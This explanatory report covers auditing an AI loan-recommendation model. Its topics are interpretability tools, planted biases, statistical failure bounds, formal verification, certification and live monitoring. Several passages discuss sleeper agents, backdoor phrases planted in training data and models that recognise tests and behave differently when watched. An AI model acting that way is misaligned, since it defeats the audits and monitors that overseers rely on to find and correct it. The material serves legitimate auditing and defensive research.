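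Some internal tools may have looked useless in Pando partly because training had damaged the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 80 of these models. They scored 86% as well as the original model on ordinary conversation, and their reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered most of their general ability.

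### Planted medical biases

Wang and colleagues then built test models closer to real use. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training taught the copies only which answer to pick, so the way they wrote out any reasoning came from the original model.

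An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. It started with ten biased answers and had 15 turns to ask questions. Looking at an internal tool used up two of those turns, which makes the comparison fairer than letting the auditor use the tool without losing turns. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor recovered the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three internal tools (honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and a newer method related to the logit lens) helped with the racial bias. On the age bias, honesty steering lowered the recovery score by 0.21. With black-box access alone, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

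How much the internal readouts revealed also varied with how much of its abilities the test model had kept. They revealed more about models with the racial bias that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about models with the gender bias that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Still, a vendor that tests its tool on one kind of doctored model can't assume the result holds for another.

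If the lender already suspects a bias of this kind, its auditor can test for it by editing the age or name in the letters. To help further, internal tools would have to point to biases that nobody had thought to test for, and whether they do so is harder to measure.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Small edits to a letter change the recommendation the lender receives, and nobody planted that fault. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for examining a model's internals help with such natural faults, using prompt edits that their CHIVE pipeline had already run. An AI predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the model showed a given behaviour. In some runs, the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about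 activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes activations in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists labelled features.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
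|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Changing how many tool calls the predictor could make or how many tokens it could inspect made no difference. Another AI model spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings, also without success. The result held for a second model and when the researchers restored the cases they had filtered out for having no clear cause. Restoring those cases matters for the lender because about half of its repeatable flips have no clear cause.

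The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but left out the connection between them. Of 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, a judge found only 3 where a description from the natural-language autoencoder stated that one caused the other. Vaguer hints were common but mostly repeated what the predictor could already read. For the lender, such a tool might output "employment" at the words "worked for" and "refusal" near the end without linking the two.

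Without that link, a predictor can easily draw the wrong conclusion. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Before it saw the descriptions, it had been leaning towards the right answer. More generally, the descriptions pushed predictions towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

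Defenders of such tools say they are better at suggesting causes than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models included that cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but an auditor should ask a good language model for hypotheses before using internal access to find them.

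### What the test left out

Karvonen and colleagues excluded every method that intervenes on the model, such as activation patching or steering. This was reasonable because a predictor that could intervene could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. But intervention is one of the main benefits of white-box access, so a study that tests three ways of reading activations doesn't show that such access is useless. The researchers leave open whether tools that examine parameters or circuits would do better, or whether the link between cause and behaviour is present in the activations but current tools miss it. They also don't know the highest score a predictor could reach, because some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

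Anyone who can run the model can try an edit, so internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The researchers regard failure on the easy questions, which an edit can settle, as a bad sign for the hard ones.

### Where internal checks do better

The same kinds of tool did help in several earlier games with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the training, which can leave traces unrelated to the current input. For example, when a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active just before it answers and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is usually in the prompt itself, so the active concepts don't look unusual.

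Internal access might help an auditor check the claim that the lender left out, that nobody planted a secret phrase in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. If the lender's vendor adapted a general-purpose model, an auditor with both versions could look for training on something unrelated to loans. A careful attacker might leave fainter traces than those in the test models, so finding no traces would be weak evidence that no phrase was planted.

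Probes are another favourable case. Sheshadri and colleagues mention probes that detect when a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, is about to do so. Detecting this is a much narrower task than explaining a decision, and researchers can measure a probe's errors on labelled examples. Once trained, a probe can also check every input with little compute while the model is in use, but it can detect only the state it was trained to detect.

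Developers already check a model's internals for things its outputs can't show. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic did this in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, looking for signs that a model knew it was being tested, or was thinking about how it would be graded, without saying so in its output. Anthropic mostly hedged these findings because there was no independent way to check them.

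The need for such checks is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to immediate safety work. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that the company has had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, in which it mattered what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions show that developers find internal checks useful enough to invest in, but they don't measure how much the checks add.

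Two Barclays analysts, Tatsat and Shater (2025), argued in *Beyond the Black Box* for using mechanistic interpretability in finance, though they acknowledged that few had adopted it. Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that by October 2026 the bank had built a system that reads the internal activity of AI agents and flags when they are about to do something risky. Tatsat and Shater also discussed their monitoring method in a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026). Mannix calls the system a research setup, so it is evidence of the bank's interest rather than of results. Its purpose also differs from that of the lender's audit. A monitor can be useful if it stops an agent in time for a person to look, even when it can't explain why the agent was about to act.

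### When the lender should ask for it

The lender's auditor can edit the letter to test whether "worked for" flips a recommendation, whether debts were decisive in a refusal and whether an applicant's age matters. These tests don't require internal access, and their results don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature label. If the auditor doesn't know what to edit, varied prompts written by a language model are the first thing to try. Gradients can then help rank the facts, particularly if the vendor limits the number of runs.

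White-box access is worth requesting for three other questions. The first is whether the vendor's extra training taught the model something unrelated to loans. The second is whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, which its written output may not show. The third is whether a known warning sign, such as the model relying on a colleague's opinion, appears in a live application. A probe could check every letter for this without several reruns. The auditor should treat each result as a reason to investigate further and confirm it by experiment where possible.

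Before paying for a tool, the lender can ask the vendor to take part in an auditing game. The auditor chooses rules to plant, and the vendor trains them into copies of the model using at least two methods. The vendor leaves other copies clean so that false accusations count against the tool. One team gets the tool, and another gets the same time and budget for black-box tests. If the second team finds as many planted rules, the lender should spend the money on more test letters instead.

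## Bounding the risk that remains after testing

More test letters narrow the range of possible failure rates, but they never bring it down to zero. If 3,000 letters produce no failure at all, the lender's model may still fail on one letter in 1,000. For systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls, no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the required rate. Mathematical proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but so far they work only for much smaller networks and simpler claims than the lender's. The auditor therefore has to state how much risk remains and when that figure stops applying. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

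### What a clean record proves

Suppose every letter has the same probability p of failure, and failures on different letters are independent. The probability that n letters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean letters, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Even so, an auditor who at first considered every failure rate equally likely should give only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 letters will all be clean too.

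Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure among the 3,000 letters would raise the 3 to 4.7 even at 95% confidence.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the limits are much looser. If only 150 of the 3,000 letters come from self-employed applicants, the limit for them is 2%.

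*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a failure at the lender counts as a pass if nobody notices it. If the people checking the recommendations notice only 80% of failures, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

### Five wordings of one letter

The auditor could also reach 3,000 runs by testing 600 applications in five wordings each, but this would be weaker evidence. If the model misjudges an application because of an unusual job, it will probably do so in several wordings, so the extra runs add less than new applications would. Statisticians often correct for such groups with

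effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of wordings per application and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same application. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 runs count. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 1,000 separate applications, and the limit is 0.3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 600, and the limit is 0.5%. A clean record has no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to count applications. Even those may not be independent if one broker wrote 50 of the letters from the same template.

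The lender's stability claim allows some flips, so it needs a different calculation. The auditor subtracts the noise floor from the flip rate for each application, then averages the differences to get the excess. Each application contributes one number, so the correlation between its wordings doesn't matter.

Suppose further repairs have reduced the true excess from 5 percentage points to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The lender wants to show with 95% confidence that the excess is below 2 points, and wants an 80% chance of succeeding. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so it needs about

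[(1.645 + 0.842) × 15 / (2 − 1)]² ≈ 1,390

applications. With only 400, as in the last test, even this improved model would pass just 38% of the time.

### A billion hours without a failure

Some life-critical systems have a target of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, but any repair would create a new version and restart the test.

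Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If one copy were tested continuously, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear.

They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the target. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

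Redundancy reduces risk less when the redundant systems tend to fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving the reliability of a single program. The same problem affects AI models, since 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant of one question. If two models each misjudge 1% of letters, the lender can't assume that both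 are wrong on only one letter in 10,000.

Engineers can also use evidence from before the test, such as design reviews or the record of similar systems. Suppose this evidence makes them 90% confident that a system meets the billion-hour target, with a 10% chance that it fails once in a million hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, which takes more than a year of testing, the 10% falls only to 9.9%. Their confidence still comes almost entirely from the earlier evidence, and they have less of that evidence for a neural network because nobody wrote rules that a reviewer could check. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its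 strictest level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

The lender's most useful response is to narrow the system's job. Butler and Finelli show that the same ten-hour target takes far less testing if the system makes few decisions and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing would take over a million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, but 16 months for one that makes one decision a day. They warn that real systems seldom combine infrequent decisions with quick tests, and that someone has to determine whether each answer was right.

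A loan model comes close to this exception, because it handles perhaps a few dozen letters a day and an auditor can run thousands through it in an hour. It also doesn't need a billion-hour target. If the lender sends loans above $20,000 and letters in other languages to its loan officers, the auditor only has to test the model on the rest. Checking 3,000 applications by hand is expensive but possible.

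### Proving that no input in a region fails

*Formal verification* mathematically proves a claim about every input in a defined region, including untested ones. The claim is usually that the network gives the same answer for every input in the region.

Most tools rely on *bound propagation*, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x, computes a = max(0, x − 0.2) and b = max(0, x − 0.3), and approves if a − b is above zero. The auditor wants to prove that it approves for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. For these inputs, a lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Because the lower bound is negative, this calculation doesn't prove that the network always approves.

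The true value of a − b is 0.1 throughout the range. The bounds are too loose because they ignore that a and b depend on the same x. One remedy is *branch and bound*, which splits the range and repeats the calculation for each part. With four equal parts, a − b is at least 0.05 in every part, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to keep a and b as formulas in x, which gives a − b = 0.1 immediately. This is harder when a neuron is zero for some inputs in the region and positive for others, because the tool then has to enclose the neuron's output between two straight lines.

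The best tools combine both remedies, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tasks included these:

| Network | Parameters | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
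| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | The advice obeys a stated rule for whole ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range keeps the label |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all of the 150,528 input values keep the label |

Most language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of simple images correctly. A loan model with 8 billion parameters would be over 100,000 times as large. The 138-million-parameter classifier does not show that size no longer matters, because some of its tasks changed only a single pixel.

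Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it may reduce its accuracy. One image classifier in the competition was right on 83.5% of test images, and the winning tool could prove its answer stable against tiny pixel changes on 66%. Another network, trained for changes up to four times as large, was right on only 57.2%, and its answer was proved stable against those changes on 35.5%.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, gave none. Many tools also model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that other software can check.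 Until then, an auditor should run two unrelated tools and compare their answers.

The lender could still use formal verification for part of its system. If a language model only filled in a form and a small network judged the entries, an auditor might prove that raising the applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. The competition included tasks of this kind. The proof would not cover mistakes the language model makes in filling in the form.

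### Certifying a majority vote

*Randomised smoothing* works with larger models because it needs only their outputs. Instead of certifying the model itself, it certifies a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. For images, the alteration is random noise with standard deviation σ. If there are two possible answers and one wins a share q of the votes, no change to the image smaller than

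σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can reverse the majority, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching value of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the change would have to be at least 0.64 in length.

For a 150-word letter, software can instead give the model copies that each show 15 randomly chosen words and hide the rest, then take a majority vote of its answers. If two words in the letter are replaced, the answer can change only on copies that show at least one of them, which is about 19% of all copies. The replacement can therefore move the vote by at most 19 percentage points, so if "approve" has more than 69% of the vote, replacing any two words cannot reverse the majority. To withstand the replacement of any four words, "approve" needs about 85%.

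Certifying a model this way reduces its accuracy, because a model that sees only a tenth of each letter will judge many applicants badly. The auditor also has to estimate the vote share from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. The guarantee also covers edits that change a letter's meaning. Replacing "never" with "often" in "I've never missed a payment" changes only one word, but it should be able to change the recommendation.

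### Which inputs have the same meaning?

A certificate for paraphrases requires a region that contains every rewording of a letter and nothing else, but nobody has a formula for that region. Even a list of acceptable synonyms can allow the meaning to change. Most readers would accept replacing "small" with "modest", "modest" with "moderate", "moderate" with "fair-sized", and "fair-sized" with "considerable", but together these swaps turn a small debt into a considerable one.

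The sentence classifier in the competition shows a common workaround. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained the results. The verification tool had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. But the box also contains points that match no sentence, and perhaps some sentences with a different meaning. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

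Ladner and Althoff instead build the region word by word. For each word, they form the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the numbers representing its synonyms, then combine the regions for all the words. This avoids listing every version of a letter, which would be impractical because 150 words with five options each give about 10¹⁰⁵ versions. However, after the bounds are carried through a whole language model, they are usually too loose to prove anything useful.

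If somebody solved that problem, the certificate would cover every combination of the listed synonyms, including those no tester would think of. It would not cover unlisted synonyms, a new sentence order or a different number of words. The tidied car letter would fall outside because it adds a word, changing "six years" to "for six years". An auditor who receives such a certificate should take 1,000 paraphrases written by people and count how many lie inside the certified region, because the proof does not apply to the rest.

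### Certified predictions and hidden rules

The rule of three has a similar gap because it applies only to letters from the source that the auditor sampled, so it gives no limit for a phrase that never occurs there. In August 2026, Shakhovska and colleagues generalized this to argue that certifying a model's predictions can't replace certifying its explanations. Their proof uses the pair of models described earlier, which differ only in the weight they give an input that is zero in every test case.

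The theorem assumes that the certificate depends only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data. Under that assumption, no measure of accuracy or confidence can distinguish the two models, however large the sample. In a numerical check, one model scored 82% in use and the other 41%. A second theorem extends the argument to inputs that are nearly always zero.

The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that they had trained to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages. Their certificate measured *conformal coverage*, the share of cases in which the set of possible answers given by the model contains the right one. The target was 90%.

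Coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90% at every level of planting, so the certificate did not reveal the planted rule. Yet adding the phrase changed the prediction to success for 39% of unpopular messages without planting, and for 99% when a fifth of the messages in one class contained it.

The explanation check also missed the hidden rule. The researchers computed feature attributions on clean messages, where the phrase never appeared and so could not receive a score. They acknowledge this limitation. They also ran each level of planting only once. With a much simpler classifier, changes in the explanations did track the attack. The theorem shows that predictions on ordinary data are not enough to rule out a hidden rule, and the language-model test gives no reason to think that adding explanations on the same data would be enough.

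If a vendor offers only black-box access, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest moving this part of the certification to the vendor's premises or a secure facility.

### When a certificate stops applying

A measured limit holds for one model, one instruction and one population of letters. A formal proof is even narrower because it applies only to one exact set of parameters. If the vendor updates the model or the lender rewrites the instruction, the old results apply to a system that is no longer in use.

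A certificate can also become invalid even if the system hasn't changed. The Telegram model's accuracy fell from 70% to 59% within five months as the messages changed, and its coverage fell from 88.6% to 81.1%. Loan letters probably change more slowly than war news, but a recession or a new phone app could bring in applicants who write differently.

Testing can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the rule of three assumes the same failure rate in tests and in use. To check for this, the auditor can mix unmarked test letters into the live system and compare the results with those from the official test. A difference would be a serious warning, but finding none would not rule out the problem, because the model may detect the test letters there too.

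Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Slow-moving matters such as management would get periodic reviews, major changes would trigger a new review, and software would continuously watch whatever changes fast. For the lender, the conditions could look like this:

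| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version, instruction and settings | Automatic comparison every day | Certificate lapses at once |
| Similar applicants and letters | Monthly comparison with the audited sample | Auditor tests the new kinds of letter |
| Flip rate within the limit | Weekly paraphrase test on live letters | Loan officers take over until the auditor finds the cause |
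| Same results in tests and in use | Unmarked test letters every quarter | Certificate lapses until the auditor can explain the difference |

The daily check depends on the vendor reporting its updates honestly. If the vendor doesn't, the lender may still detect a change by rerunning a fixed set of letters every day.

### Monitoring the model in use

The lender can monitor flips without knowing which applicants deserve a loan. Suppose it paraphrases 100 live letters every week and raises an alarm if six or more decisions flip. If the true flip rate is 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 65 weeks. If the rate rises to 6%, the alarm goes off in 56% of weeks, so the lender notices after about two weeks on average. Monitoring accuracy takes much longer, because a borrower may take years to default.

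Shakhovska and colleagues tried to estimate errors without waiting for correct answers. Their monitor combined changes in the inputs and in the model's explanations with the model's uncertainty. Its score tended to rise with the true error rate, with rank correlations of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit posts about climate. But these figures come from only a handful of months and years, so they could easily be partly due to chance.

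The monitor also helped identify cases to set aside. When it withheld the most doubtful 30% of Telegram messages, the error rate on the rest fell from 29% to 23%. This implies that the model was wrong on about 43% of the withheld messages, only slightly better than a coin toss. A lender could send such cases to a person, who would improve on the model by getting more than about 57% of them right.

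### Whether people catch the errors

Having an employee check every recommendation sounds safer still, but it can make the results worse. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of applications. The employees correct 40% of those errors but also overturn 5% of the correct recommendations. The final error rate is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

so the lender has paid for a review that slightly increased its errors.

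People often accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. Shakhovska and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer look trustworthy just when a person most needs to doubt it. They don't measure this effect, but their warning is consistent with the experiment that Krishna and colleagues cite, in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing mistakes. It would be unwise to assume that the written reasons help the lender's employees catch errors.

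The auditor can measure how well the employees catch wrong recommendations. Two senior loan officers choose files where they agree that the recommendation is wrong, and the auditor mixes these into the employees' normal work, along with files where the recommendation is right. Half the employees see the recommendation first, and the other half write down their own decision before seeing it. If the second group catches more errors without overturning more correct recommendations, the lender should adopt that order for everyone. The test should continue at a low rate after certification, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. Even if the employees catch all of 60 planted errors, they could still be missing up to 5% of similar errors, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence.
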